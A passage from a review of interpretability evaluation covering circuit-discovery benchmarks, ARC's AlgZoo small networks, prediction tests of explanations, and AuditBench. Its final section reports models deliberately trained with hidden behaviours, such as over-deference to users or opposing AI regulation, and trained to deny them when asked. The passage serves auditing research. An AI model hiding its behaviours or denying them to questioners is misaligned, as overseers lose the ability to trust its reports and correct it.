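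Later results have mostly extended the comparison on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. The best lowered CMD on GPT-2 small to 0.02, which edge activation patching had already reached, and none of the eight has a score on the known circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested another method, RelP, on five tasks in Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

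Even when no circuit is known, the ranking of methods depends on the score used. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared JuntaLearner and MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. JuntaLearner had a much better CMD, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92.

### Small networks that remain unexplained

Some small networks are hard to explain, contrary to an assumption behind the worry about carrying results over. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has published examples in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on exactly specified tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they take in one number at a time and update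 a set of hidden neurons after each.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has two hidden neurons and must pick the smaller of two numbers. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. In the hand-built version, after both numbers are read, one neuron holds the second number minus the first and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative results set to 0. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position. The trained network does nearly the same, but for about one in 13,000 pairs, it picks the larger of two almost equal numbers.

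| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy, trained network | Accuracy, hand-built network | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | 100% | Understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partly understood |

In the network with 432 parameters, ARC found neurons that hold the largest number so far with one number left out. These values are useful for this task because the smallest of them is the second-largest number. In the list 4, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, and leaving out either of the others gives 9. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, but that network needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has 16. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC hasn't explained have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the hand-built network. The hand-built algorithm would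 therefore be the wrong reference for the trained network, even though it solves the same task and resembles part of that network.

ARC scores an explanation by whether someone can use it to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, instead of estimating the accuracy by running the network on random lists. This method doesn't require a reference mechanism.

The first is to compare its error with the error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, a handful of operations gave the network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to get that close. ARC's open challenge is to match sampling on the network with 432 parameters. Someone could match it on one network by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered networks.

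The second, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit. For the smallest network, ARC checked the signs and sizes of weights (14 bits), compared four pairs of coefficients (4 bits), and confirmed that two other pairs were equal to within 1 part in 2,048 (22 bits). ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if the total, here 40 bits, is no more than the amount of optimisation that training needed to select the network. In a larger network, checking every case separately would add far too many bits, so an explanation can score well only if it is based on real regularities.

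Both scores work on any network with measurable accuracy, but an explanation's score depends mainly on one number. Two contradictory explanations of what a neuron does could therefore give equally good estimates.

Small size doesn't make a network hard to explain either. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes small transformers that researchers could rewrite as readable programs. These had learned simple tasks well enough to handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. ARC makes a stronger case for studying small networks than the claim that they resemble large ones. It argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so nobody should expect to understand a language model fully before they can understand networks with a few hundred parameters.

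### Testing explanations by prediction

A tester can also check whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do on new inputs, without checking the mechanism itself. If the prediction is specific enough, running the model will show whether it is right. Defenders of the pragmatic view ask for this kind of usefulness.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to behaviours that nobody had planted. When explaining a piece of code, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. An AI agent hypothesised that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

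The researchers collected many such experiments and turned them into claims that an edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. A second agent saw the original conversation and judged how likely each claim was to be true. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools that interpret a model's internal values. Activation oracles answer questions about those values, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders list the active features.

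None of the tools improved the predictions, although similar tools had clearly helped agents find behaviours that researchers had planted in models. Replacing the predicting agent with other companies' models didn't change the result, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

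This is direct evidence that success in a setting with a known answer may not carry over, though the two tasks, finding a hidden behaviour and predicting the effect of an edit, also differed. The conversation alone may also contain most of the useful clues. The researchers barred tools that intervene on the model, because an agent could use them to come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching.

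Prediction tests can't always replace a reference mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not internal computation. An explanation such as "The parameter names mislead the model" could be true of many mechanisms. Prediction tests of this kind could not distinguish the two parity networks described earlier.

### Planting a behaviour

Researchers can also train a model to have a particular behaviour and check whether a tool helps someone find it. They know the behaviour is there, even if they don't know how the model produces it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for such tests. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and a tool's score is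 how much it helps the agent find the behaviour.

Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only had other models write varied prompts for the target. Finding a behaviour this way may be enough for an auditor, but it isn't evidence that anyone has understood the mechanism. The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made them harder to audit. A tool's score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

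Researchers need to check even that a planted behaviour is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison. Only seven passed. A tool that found nothing in one of the other six might have been correct, just as an explainer could be correct to omit a planted motif that a graph network had never learned to use.

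False alarms are harder to judge because the researchers know one behaviour they put into the model but have no complete list of its behaviours. If a tool reports a different behaviour, the report may be an error, or the model may have a real behaviour that nobody intended.
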